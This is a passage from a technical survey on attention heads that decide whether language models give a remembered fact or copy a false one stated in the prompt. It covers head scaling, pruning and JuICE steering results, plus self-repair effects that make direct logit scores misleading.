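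### Random heads and larger factors

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher and three colleagues at the University of Amsterdam repeated the main experiments and got similar results. They also altered randomly chosen heads in the same GPT-2 layers as L10H7 and L11H10, using four random seeds. With factors up to 10, the model kept giving mostly stated answers. The gain in remembered answers therefore depends on altering the two selected heads, not just any heads in those layers.

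They then varied the wording of both sentences. Besides the plain form ("iPhone was developed by Google"), they used "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" and "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by Google". The table shows how many prompts out of 10,000 GPT-2 completed with the remembered answer.

| First sentence | Second sentence | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
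|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| Plain | "Consider" | 87 | 603 | 2,209 | 6,175 | 3,924 | 13 |
| Plain | "Many people know" | 98 | 749 | 2,640 | 6,066 | 3,474 | 5 |
| "Consider" | Plain | 506 | 2,186 | 4,895 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 6 | 45 | 267 | 2,896 | 4,481 | 61 |
| "Consider" | "Many people know" | 19 | 259 | 1,279 | 5,636 | 4,794 | 12 |
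| "Many people know" | Plain | 451 | 1,928 | 4,465 | 6,988 | 3,817 | 2 |
| "Many people know" | "Consider" | 79 | 761 | 2,452 | 6,126 | 3,264 | 3 |
| "Many people know" | "Many people know" | 2 | 10 | 82 | 2,990 | 3,297 | 15 |

In every row, removing the two heads' attention to the stated answer (α = 0) reduces the number of remembered answers, and a moderate increase raises it a great deal. The effect therefore holds for more than one sentence pattern. The best factor is 10 when the two sentences have the same structure and 5 when they differ. The researchers suggest that matching sentences encourage copying more strongly, so overcoming it takes more suppression.

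At α = 100, the remembered answer almost disappears. The model mostly produces other words rather than returning to the stated answer, which the researchers attribute to instability. The final normalisation step is a likely cause. Multiplying an attention weight by 100 makes the head's output so long that σ grows sharply, which shrinks every other component's contribution, including the support for the remembered answer.

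Most of what remains is the output of the two altered heads. It lowers "Google" but does little to raise "Apple", so unrelated words can rank highest. Altering random heads also began to cause low-quality answers at factors above 10, which fits this explanation.

### Subjects that contain the answer

In 6,229 of the 10,000 CounterFact prompts in GPT-2's dataset, the subject contains the right answer, as with "Nintendo DS Lite" or "Microsoft Office 2007". The model could answer these correctly by copying from the product's name, without recalling anything.

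*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* reports that with α = 10, GPT-2 gave the right answer for 71% of the prompts where the subject contained it, but for only 23% of the others. For 45% of those other prompts, it gave neither the right answer nor the false one. Lowering the logit of the false answer seems to have helped GPT-2 mainly when it could copy the right one from elsewhere in the prompt.

The second replication reached the same conclusion by sorting the prompts by topic. With α = 5, right answers outnumbered stated ones in only three categories: vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms. The first two make up more than half the dataset and consist almost entirely of questions about which company makes a product.

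The results for Pythia-6.9B are better evidence that a model can answer from memory once copying is weaker. Only 2,855 of its prompts have the answer in the subject. Among the remaining 7,145, the intervention raised the share of remembered answers from about 30% to about 40%. This gain is harder to explain by copying, but it is only half the 20 points reported for all prompts.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* replaced the word "Redefine" with other words and applied the same intervention to GPT-2 with α = 5. The share of remembered answers among the two candidates was 31% after "Review" and 50% after "Validate".

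A larger change came from turning the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 then gave the remembered answer in 49.8% of cases without any intervention, about the same share as with the original wording and multiplied attention.

Combining the question with the intervention raised remembered answers from 50% to 64% of all prompts and reduced stated answers from 50% to 4%. The intervention was therefore much better at preventing the false answer than at producing the right one. The share of remembered answers rises to 94% if we leave out replies that match neither answer, which made up 1,403 of the 4,329.

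### When the prompt is true

If the selected heads worked only against false statements, strengthening them should do no harm when the prompt is true. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* tested this by replacing the false answer in each prompt with the correct one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Remembering and copying then produce the same word, so the task should be easy.

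The intervention made both models less accurate on this task. GPT-2 gave the right answer less than 90% of the time at α = 5 and less than 70% of the time at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at α = 10, and its wrong answers were mostly words such as "the" and "also". The heads suppress an answer because the prompt contains it, whether or not the answer is true.

This limits how useful the intervention could be in practice. It could protect a model against a planted falsehood, but would also make it less likely to use a correct document. Someone would need to know in advance which statements to distrust, and the heads don't provide that information.

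### Differences between kinds of answer

The same replication sorted the prompts by the kind of answer they call for, such as a location, a language or an organisation. In GPT-2, the direct scores of the most important heads varied in size between categories but kept the same sign. The kind of answer made more difference than the kind of subject.

In Pythia-6.9B, some heads changed sign. L24H5 favoured the stated answer when the answer was a location and the remembered answer when it was a language. Its score over the whole dataset averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search based on averages would have missed it. L18H10 also changed sign and averaged 0.00.

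A singular value decomposition of L24H5 gave words associated mainly with English-speaking Commonwealth countries, which suggests some specialisation by subject. The changes of sign also show that one set of heads may not suit every kind of fact. But the researchers didn't test separate interventions for each category, so it isn't known whether choosing heads by category would steer Pythia better.

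### Results in newer models

The method transferred poorly to Llama 3.1 8B. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* found one head, L27H20, that strongly favoured the stated answer, while support for the remembered answer was spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20 raised the share of remembered answers only from 15% to 22%. Multiplying the attention of the two heads that most favoured the remembered answer by 5 had a similarly small effect.

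Altering more heads gave larger changes in models that also process images. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures that contradict common sense and had them complete a sentence about each one. For example, they paired a picture of a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". The remembered answer is "moon", and the picture takes the place of the false statement. They used each head's contributions to the logits to select 20 heads that favoured the remembered answer and 20 that favoured the picture. They then increased the first group's attention to the text and reduced the second group's attention to the image.

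In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, this raised the share of remembered answers from 27% to 74%, and the opposite changes lowered it to 16%. In Gemma3-12B, the share rose from 18% to 83%. Making the same changes to 100 random heads had little effect. Reducing the second group's attention to the image did not change accuracy on POPE, which tests whether models recognise what is in a picture, so the side effects on ordinary image recognition seem small.

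The researchers changed both groups of heads at once, so the 74% doesn't separate the effect of strengthening one source from the effect of weakening the other. A separate experiment suggests that weakening the picture's influence may be enough. When they erased the parts of the image that the second group attended to most, LLaVA-NeXT's share of remembered answers rose to around 80% without any change to the heads.

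*To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) supports this reading with experiments that add a vector to a model's activations. The vector is the model's average activation on sentences that mention a false answer in passing, minus its average activation on sentences that assert that answer. Adding 30 times this vector at the stated answer's tokens made Gemma2-2B give the remembered answer to up to 66% of the questions in one test set. In the model's later layers, attention to the stated answer fell and attention to the subject of the question rose.

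The result depended heavily on where the vector was added. Adding it at the subject or the last token also made the model copy less, but did not bring back the remembered answer. Preventing copying is therefore not always enough to make a model recall.

To induce copying, the researchers needed only −3 times the vector, and several positions worked with little loss of fluency. They conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. This is true of the intervention's size and side effects but not of its success rate, since Gemma2-2B copied the stated answer in at most 34% of cases on the same test set. The recall and copying experiments started from different prompts, so 66% and 34% are not directly comparable.

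### Stronger recall or weaker copying

A rise in remembered answers can reflect either more support for the remembered answer or less support for the stated one, and the same is true of a positive direct score. Distinguishing stronger recall from weaker copying therefore requires other evidence.

The evidence suggests that strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 weakens copying of the stated answer. Both heads mainly lower that answer's logit, and strengthening them hurts performance when the prompt is true. Much of the rise from 4% to 50% also came from prompts where the model could copy the right answer from the subject. In Pythia-6.9B, the intervention helped the remembered answer even when the model could not copy it from the subject, but it also hurt performance on true statements. Most likely, the intervention suppressed the stated answer, so existing recall determined the output more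 often.

When L15H7 was reversed in Pythia-1.4b, remembered answers almost vanished and the model began to repeat whole sentences from the prompt, so the large effect combined weaker recall with more copying. This is good evidence that the head matters for remembered capitals, but not that a researcher can use it to improve recall.

The result most likely to reflect stronger recall is the rise from 43% to 50% when Yu and colleagues strengthened that same head, because its weights favour geographical words. But the gain is small and could have come partly from less copying. A more direct test would strengthen the head on prompts without a false statement, using capitals that the model ranks just below a wrong answer. If the right capitals then ranked first, less copying could not explain the improvement.

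## Heads that change role from one prompt to another

The labels "memory head" and "context head" are useful only if a head favours the same source across prompts. Yu and colleagues chose their heads using prompts with a single wording, and in Pythia-6.9B some heads' scores change sign depending on the kind of answer. Steering by scaling a head whose effect has reversed pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

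### Pruning heads found by path patching

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, argued for a fixed division of heads. Their prompts were of the same kind, about capitals, and covered only countries whose capital the model already knew. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used gradients to estimate how much each head mattered for the remembered answer and for the one stated in the prompt. Some heads in the middle and late layers mattered more for one answer and some for the other, and they suggested that the two groups might be mutually exclusive.

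This evidence is weaker than the word "exclusive" implies. Ranking heads by the difference between two importance scores gives two separate lists even if most heads contribute to both answers. The importance scores also ignore sign, so a head that strongly suppresses the remembered answer counts as important for it.

For steering, they used path patching, a technique close to the one Basu and colleagues used to isolate a component's direct effect. To find the heads that matter for the stated answer, they:

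1. ran the model on the normal prompt and recorded every head's output;
2. ran it on a corrupted prompt, with a marker for an unknown word in place of the stated capital, and recorded the outputs again;
3. repeated the normal run with every head fixed at its first output, except for one head, which got its output from the corrupted run.

The head's score is

[P(stated) − P(remembered)] in the normal run − [P(stated) − P(remembered)] in the patched run

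To find the heads that matter for the remembered answer, they hid the country's name instead and reversed the subtraction. They held only the heads fixed, so some of a head's effect may still pass through MLP layers.

PH3, the steering method, zeroes the heads whose scores for the desired answer are most negative. Jin and colleagues used 200 examples to choose how many heads to remove, and removing 5%, or 60 heads in GPT-2 XL, usually worked well. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, PH3 raised the average share of remembered capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. In the other direction, it raised the share of stated capitals from 50.3% to 88.8%.

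The first result is far better than the rise from 43% to 50% that Yu and colleagues got by strengthening one head. Removing dozens of heads and leaving out countries whose capital the model didn't know probably explain much of the difference. Prompting alone did not work in GPT-2 XL, where an instruction to ignore the context reduced the share of remembered capitals from 59% to 13%.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether pruning the heads they had found with capitals worked for other facts. They concluded that the heads were universal, but the results were uneven. In LLaMA2-7B, pruning raised the share of remembered answers about continents from 31% to 91%. In LLaMA2-13B, it raised that share only from 6% to 12%, while the share of stated answers fell from 93% to 45%. About 43% of the answers were then neither remembered nor stated, so the pruning had mostly suppressed the stated answer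 without restoring the remembered one.

On 1,000 ordinary questions with retrieved passages, the paper reports an average gain of 6.2 points in recall, a measure of whether the reply contains the right answer. That figure includes the effect of an added instruction. Without the instruction, pruning 3% of the heads raised recall by 4.8 points on average in the three models tested, and pruning 5% raised it less.

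One of their experiments already suggested that a head's role might depend on the prompt. When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention to different parts of the prompt indicated that the model copied this answer from the true statement, whereas with only a false statement it had extracted it from the country's name. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that the heads may have other functions, and that their study did not test how pruning affects the model's other abilities.

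### The same heads with a longer passage

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the prompt supports the false answer at greater length. They wrote each question in three versions. The first had no false statement, and the second had one false sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing". The third had a coherent passage that also described Beijing as the heart of France and a centre of politics and the arts.

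Heads in Gemma-2b were removed one at a time to measure how each removal changed the probabilities of the two answers. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the stated answer after a single false sentence.

| Head removed | Stated answer, one sentence | Remembered answer, one sentence | Stated answer, passage | Remembered answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
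| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

After a single sentence of context, all four heads favour the remembered answer, since removing them makes it less likely. (The paper calls them "context heads", the reverse of the usual label, because removing them promotes the answer in the context.) After a passage, L9H3 and L13H5 favour the answer stated in the context instead. Removing these two heads would therefore make the model more likely to follow the single sentence but less likely to follow the passage.

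Some of this reversal may be a general effect of damaging the model. When Li and colleagues removed whole attention or MLP layers, the remembered answer became less likely in nearly every case without a false statement, and more likely in nearly every case with a passage. An answer's probability can hardly rise when it is already near 1 or fall when it is near 0. But L8H0 and L15H6 kept their roles, so damage doesn't always push in the same direction. A comparison with random heads would show how much of the reversal is specific to L9H3 and L13H5.

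The measurements are total effects, so they don't show whether the heads' outputs changed or later components responded to them differently. Either change creates the same problem for someone choosing a scaling factor.

### When interventions interact

Removing many heads together can raise the probability of the remembered answer less than removing a few. Li and colleagues used a small sample of prompts with passages to rank heads by how much removing each one raised this probability. They then removed the top-ranked heads together on the remaining prompts. The average probability was 0.03 with no heads removed, 0.12 with one removed, 0.24 with three and 0.14 with ten.

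The first-order formula for scaling predicts that the effects of several interventions on the logit difference add up. The amount by which this prediction fails is the interaction:

interaction = effect of both changes − effect of the first alone − effect of the second alone

Li and colleagues use a theoretical model with two layers and one attention head per layer to explain how an interaction can arise. The first head adds information about each token to the token after it. This lets the second head find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. The second head can also attend to the subject and produce the answer learned in training, so it supports both answers.

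These numbers are invented but follow the formulas. In the Poland prompt, the second head gives "London" a weight of 0.51 and "Poland" a weight of 0.20, and each unit of weight adds 10 to the corresponding answer's logit. Without the first head, the second head can't locate "London", so its weight on "London" falls to 0.02 and its weight on "Poland" rises to 0.40.

| Intervention | "Warsaw" | "London" | Logit difference |
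|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 5.1 | −3.1 |
| Remove the first head | 4.0 | 0.2 | +3.8 |
| Remove the second head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the first and subtract the second's original output | 2.0 | −4.9 | +6.9 |

Removing the first head changes the logit difference by +6.9, and removing the second changes it by +3.1. If the effects were additive, removing both would change it by +10.0, but the change is only +3.1, so the interaction is −6.9. Once the first head is gone, the second mainly supports "Warsaw", and removing it too reduces the gain from +6.9 to +3.1.

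### Steering with saved outputs

The last row of the table shows the idea behind JuICE (Just Run Twice), the steering method that Li and colleagues propose. It has two stages. The first chooses heads whose effects are consistent:

1. Take a few facts (four in the main experiments) and write each one without a false statement, with a false sentence and with a passage.
2. For each head, add positive and negative multiples of its output to that output, one multiple at a time, and measure the change in the probability of the desired answer. Total the changes separately for positive and negative multiples, and for each version of the prompt.
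3. Make one list of heads to strengthen and another of heads to weaken. Discard a head from a list if its total for that direction is negative on any version.
4. Add up the remaining totals across the versions and keep the highest-scoring heads in each list. Li and colleagues kept five in smaller models and ten in larger ones.

The second stage runs the model twice on each new prompt:

5. Run the model unchanged and save the output h₁ of each chosen head.
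6. Run it again and add a multiple of the saved output to the head's new output h₂:

h₂ → h₂ + βh₁

The researchers use validation examples to choose one positive value of β for the heads they strengthen and one negative value for those they weaken. Ordinary scaling needs only one run and gives (1 + β)h₂ instead.

If β is −1, ordinary scaling removes the head, while JuICE leaves h₂ − h₁, the change that the other interventions caused in the head's output. In the example, this change adds 2.0 to "Warsaw" and subtracts 4.9 from "London", which restores the full +10.0. The two methods differ only when one chosen head is in a later layer than another, because otherwise h₁ and h₂ are equal.

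Removing only the first head would also have worked in the example, but with saved outputs a researcher doesn't need to know which heads depend on which. In a real model, later MLP layers can still respond unpredictably, so the effects won't add up exactly.

Li and colleagues chose the heads using only prompts about capitals, then tested them on six kinds of facts. The table shows how often the models gave the right answer after a passage supporting a false one, averaged over the six kinds.

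| Model | Unaltered | PH3 | Ordinary scaling | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 0.2% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.4% | 39.2% | 73.7% | 84.7% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.8% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Phi-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 50.2% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.0% | 43.2% | 51.6% | 63.5% |

In the table, ordinary scaling uses the same selection procedure as JuICE, so the difference between their results isolates the benefit of the second run. That benefit ranges from 3 points in OLMo to 21 in Gemma. Ordinary scaling also beat PH3 in every model, which suggests that the selection procedure and the choice of scaling factors mattered too. After a single false sentence, PH3 did about as well as JuICE in Llama 2 (82.0% versus 82.5%) and slightly better in OLMo (78.4% versus 77.5%).

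JuICE barely reduced accuracy on prompts without a false statement and sometimes raised it. For questions about who wrote a book, accuracy rose from 6% to 56% in StableLM and from 56% to 87% in Llama 3. A reduction in copying can't explain these gains, because the prompts contained no false answer to copy. The models' recall may have improved, or they may have become more likely to name an author immediately.

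The method can also make models follow the prompt. One task asks for a familiar saying with an unusual ending, such as "early" after "Better late than". Llama 3's average accuracy across five datasets rose from 43% to 67%. The largest gain, from 25% to 75%, was on the dataset used to choose the heads. On the other four, the average rose from 48% to 65%.

Rewording the prompts reduced the benefit of JuICE in some models. When the prompts followed passages, Llama 3's accuracy with JuICE fell from 85% on the original wording to 71% on randomly chosen wordings, while Gemma's fell only from 73% to 71%.

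The second run adds computation, and the saved outputs take up memory. Li and colleagues expect only a slight effect on speed but report no timings. Two full runs would take about twice the computation of one, although the first could stop after the last chosen head. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether strengthening remembered answers makes a model reject true statements in the prompt, as it did in GPT-2 and Pythia.

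### When both answers come from training

A head might support both answers even when the prompt contains neither. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied models that had learned contradictory facts in training. They invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. For 1,000 of these people, they added a second biography that contradicted the first about the person's university or employer.

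The institutions' names were random strings, such as "University of Ukopnwm" and "University of Ohfgrgr". Each began with a different token, so the first token identified the answer. The researchers continued training four models on these biographies: GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B. For a more realistic test, they trained the models on passages from DynamicQA, a dataset that includes facts that change over time or are disputed. They also created contradictory versions of half the passages.

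For each prompt, they calculated every head's direct contribution to each answer's logit and selected the top 30 heads for each answer. They kept only prompts where the model gave the answer from the second, contradictory text, and counted an intervention as successful if the model switched to the first answer. One method set the 30 heads supporting the second answer to zero. Another used the two-run part of JuICE to strengthen the 30 heads supporting the first answer by a factor of 5.

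Many heads were on both lists. Pham and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only the heads that supported one answer strongly.

| Model and method | Synthetic, all 30 heads | Synthetic, specialised heads | DynamicQA, all 30 heads | DynamicQA, specialised heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, zero ablation | 65% | 67% | 43% | 41% |
| GPT-2 XL, JuICE | 96% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, zero ablation | 43% | 84% | 46% | 41% |
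| Llama-3.2-1B, JuICE | 92% | 99% | 57% | 73% |
| OPT-2.7B, zero ablation | 48% | 99% | 52% | 51% |
| OPT-2.7B, JuICE | 99% | 100% | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B, zero ablation | 43% | 82% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B, JuICE | 84% | 97% | 48% | 56% |

On the synthetic biographies, removing only the specialised heads roughly doubled the success of zero ablation in three of the models, despite altering far fewer heads. Removing a head that supports both answers equally doesn't change which one has the higher logit, and a ranking by logit difference would already exclude most such heads.

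Filtering did not help zero ablation on DynamicQA. On average, 5 to 11 specialised heads remained, compared with 7 to 14 for the synthetic biographies. Pham and colleagues suggest that real names occur in many contexts during the original training, so fewer heads support only one of them. The clean separation between heads may therefore be partly due to the invented names.

The high success rates for JuICE call for some caution. The researchers selected heads separately for each prompt, using the answer they wanted, then added those heads' saved contributions to that answer, multiplied by five. This comes close to raising the answer's logit directly. The results show that these heads can change the output, but the method wouldn't help someone who doesn't already know which of the two facts is right.

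Some heads mattered across many facts, ranking among the top 30 for at least half of the synthetic prompts. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from a model trained without the contradictions changed the answer in 5% to 52% of synthetic cases and 3% to 29% of DynamicQA cases. The same replacement with heads chosen separately for each prompt did so in 68% to 98% of synthetic cases and 35% to 61% of DynamicQA cases.

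The gap is partly due to the small number of heads in GPT-2 XL that met the condition, which was only five. But Llama-3.2-1B had 27 such heads, nearly as many as the 30 chosen for each prompt, and its success rate on synthetic conflicts was still 47% instead of 81%. The set of heads that decides between two answers therefore seems to depend on the fact as well as the form of the prompt.

### What decides which answer wins

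Experiments on whole models show that many features of a prompt could change a head's measured role. Fouilhé and colleagues varied the wording, length and order of prompts given to 31 models, without intervening on any heads. A coherent passage supporting the false answer made every model give that answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points and a maximum of 57.

Other changes were less predictable. The text about plant cells that greatly increased copying in Pythia-2.8b lowered the share of stated answers by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3. Moving the text in front of the false statement reduced the share of prompts on which Pythia-2.8b preferred the stated capital from 93% to 41%.

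Repeating the false statement once made every Pythia model favour it at least 85% of the time. Changing "is" to "is not" reduced the preference for the stated city from 51% to 9% in Pythia-12b. The same change made almost no difference in Pythia-160m, which still favoured that city 97% of the time, so small models can copy a city that the prompt rules out.

Larger models generally gave more remembered answers, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across all the kinds of facts. This is partly because smaller models know fewer of the facts. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't say who wrote any of the books even without a false statement, so their failure to resist false authors doesn't show how they choose between sources.

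Post-training had opposite effects in different model families. Compared with their base models, the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave remembered answers to questions about capitals 41 points more often, while the post-trained Qwen3 models gave them 10 points less often. A head's label may therefore not carry over from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) tracks heads through instruction tuning with an index of how much each one serves both functions, so that heads don't have to be assigned to a single category.

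### What an average over one template leaves out

A template is a fixed wording into which researchers insert different countries and cities. A head's score on one prompt can be written as

score = head's overall average + effect of the template + effect of the fact + remainder

If every prompt uses the same template, a head's average score includes that template's effect, which can't be separated from the head's overall average using that data. Adding more countries makes the average more precise but doesn't solve this problem. The standard deviation across prompts doesn't show the template's effect either, because it measures only how the score varies between facts.

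Mixing templates is not enough if the researcher reports a single average, because a head's label then depends on the proportions in the dataset. Removing L9H3 in Gemma changed the probability of the remembered answer by −0.08 after a false sentence and by +0.09 after a passage. In an equal mixture, the average is +0.005, so the head seems unimportant. With nine false sentences for every passage, the average is −0.063, and the head looks like a memory head.

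A ranking of heads can also be consistent across prompts of the same kind without showing that the top heads are specific to the task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ranked 144 heads by their effect on a copying task, and the ranking on held-out prompts was almost identical (correlation 0.974). Ablating the top five had an average effect of 0.412 nats (units of natural logarithm), compared with 0.029 for random heads. But after subtracting their effect on an arithmetic task, 0.139 nats remained, which was within the range that covered 90% of the random results, so the evidence that these heads were specific to copying was weak.

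Researchers should therefore report a head's average score and spread separately for each template, and check whether the sign stays the same. JuICE's selection rule similarly rejects heads whose effect reverses between types of conflict. However, this can exclude heads like L9H3 that have large effects on particular prompts. Using such a head would require a scaling factor that changes with the prompt, and a way to recognise the kind of prompt.

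## Why the direct score can differ from the measured effect

The first-order prediction for an intervention leaves out the reactions of later components. The total effect includes them:

total effect = logit difference with the component altered − normal logit difference

The logit difference is a sum of scores in both runs, so the total effect is also a sum:

total effect = change in the component's own score + changes in later components' scores + effect of the new σ

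All scores here use σ from the normal run, and the last term covers whatever difference the new σ makes.

In the worked example, halving head A lowers its own score by 0.8. The predicted logit difference is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which puts "London" ahead. But suppose the MLP's score rises from −0.3 to +0.3 in response. This restores 0.6, so the total effect is only −0.2. The logit difference ends at +0.1, and "Warsaw" still leads by about 52 to 48.

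### Clean-up

Later components sometimes erase what an earlier one wrote, even in an ordinary run. Dao and colleagues found a clear case in gelu-4l, a small transformer with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. They followed the output h of one head in layer 0, L0H2, through the residual stream x using a projection ratio:

projection ratio = (x · h) / (h · h)

A ratio of 1 means the stream still contains the head's whole output, and 0 means nothing remains in that direction. Across 300 passages of 1,024 tokens, the median ratio was about 1 after L0H2 ran and stayed there through layer 1. It fell to about 0 after the layer 2 attention heads, six of which wrote vectors pointing opposite to L0H2's output and together removed about 90% of it.

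The researchers tested whether the six heads were responding to L0H2 by subtracting its output from what the layer 2 heads read through their value matrices. Everything else in the model still received the original output. Most of the erasure stopped, so the six heads were removing a vector they had read from the stream. This erasure might serve to free up space once later layers no longer use the information.

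Clean-up makes direct scores misleading. Suppose that L0H2's output has a score of +1.0 and that later heads remove 90% of it. The later heads' scores then total −0.9, leaving a net contribution of +0.1 to the logit difference. Doubling L0H2's output would add another 1.0 but cause the later heads to subtract another 0.9, so the logit difference would rise by only 0.1. The scores don't show this dependence, and make it look as if one head strongly raises the logit difference while several others lower it. Checking that all the scores add up to the model's logit difference wouldn't reveal the problem, because the sum includes both the +1.0 and the −0.9.

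Dao and colleagues constructed four prompts to show that a head's direct score can differ from its measured effect. After "I went to university at Michigan", the model's top prediction was "State", 1.89 logits ahead of "University". L0H2 had a sizeable direct score on this prompt. When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length, its score hardly changed, while the scores of the other heads they tested changed greatly under the same replacement. L0H2's score therefore can't depend on the link between "Michigan" and "State". The head seems to track positions in the text, and its output happens to align with certain unembedding vectors.

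In ordinary text, the cancellation is harder to see from the scores alone. Across about 30,000 positions, L0H2's score had a correlation of only −0.159 with the combined score of the six heads, which probably have other functions as well. The correlation was −0.716 when the combined score included only what those heads wrote as a result of reading L0H2's output.

A similar pattern exists in much larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, each layer's vector tended to point partly against that of the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Layers further apart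 did not oppose each other. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the pattern, so direct scores may be a better guide to total effects in GPT-2 than in Llama.

Patrawala and colleagues examined neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B that showed the pattern, focusing on the directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly. The next layer almost completely reversed some of these directions and reinforced others by about half. A direct score for a component in the earlier layer could therefore be far too high or somewhat too low, depending on which directions matter for the two answers.

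When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input, the next layer's correction opposed it more strongly, and when they shrank the contribution, the correction weakened. They suggest this may be why steering often requires extreme amplification, but they did not test this. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of each model's layers, so it should distort the scores of heads in late layers less.

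### Self-repair

Ablating a component often does less damage than its direct score implies. *The Hydra Effect*, by Thomas McGrath and four colleagues at Google DeepMind, documented this for factual recall. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 CounterFact prompts that it could complete correctly, with no false statements added. For each attention and MLP layer, they calculated the direct score for the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn and measured how far the answer's logit fell.

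For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct score, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some later MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when middle layers were ablated, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer with a direct score of 1.0 would lower the logit by about 0.3.

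Whole attention layers contain many heads, and ablating one is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined

self-repair = total effect − change in the head's own score

If a head has a direct score of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Self-repair was measured for every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens, and the experiment was repeated on other models, including Llama-7B. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct scores were highest.

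The amount of repair varied so much between tokens that no simple correction would work. For some heads, the direct score on a token had no clear relation to the effect of ablation. On some tokens, ablating a head with a positive score even raised the correct token's logit. An average repair rate from one set of prompts would therefore be a poor basis for choosing the scaling factor on another.

#### The part due to normalisation

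Even a head with no attention or MLP layers after it can show self-repair. Removing its output usually shortens the final vector, so the model divides the other components' outputs by a smaller σ, which enlarges their scores.

Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one head of Pythia-160M lowered σ on all the tokens where the head's direct score was highest. Mean ablation lowered σ on 98.75% of those tokens, and resample ablation on 90.66%.

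One estimate is that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. This estimate is rough. It covers the logit of a single token, on the 2% of tokens where the head matters most, and each token's share was limited to between 0% and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme.

Like the error from freezing σ, this effect is probably much smaller when the remembered and stated answers have similar logits, and it can't change which answer has the higher logit. The self-repair that matters most for steering therefore comes from later heads and MLP layers.

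Individual neurons account for some of this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the last MLP layer that normally counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But different neurons responded on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for restoration on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so freezing a fixed handful of neurons wouldn't prevent self-repair.

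#### Repair in smaller and larger models

An exact accounting of self-repair on a logit difference comes from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. The task was the one with Mary and John, so the model had to retrieve a name from the prompt and not a fact from training. The researchers removed heads that support the right name and divided the result as follows:

loss in logit difference = removed score − reduced copy suppression − extra support from other components − effect of the new σ

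Removing the heads that support the correct name leaves copy-suppressing heads with less to suppress. When the researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, reduced suppression restored 0.32 logits, other components restored 0.51, and the change in σ accounted for the remaining 0.14.

They then compared six Pythia models, removing enough heads in each to take away a combined score of about 0.8.

| Pythia model | Removed score | Loss in logit difference | Share of removed score lost |
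|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% |

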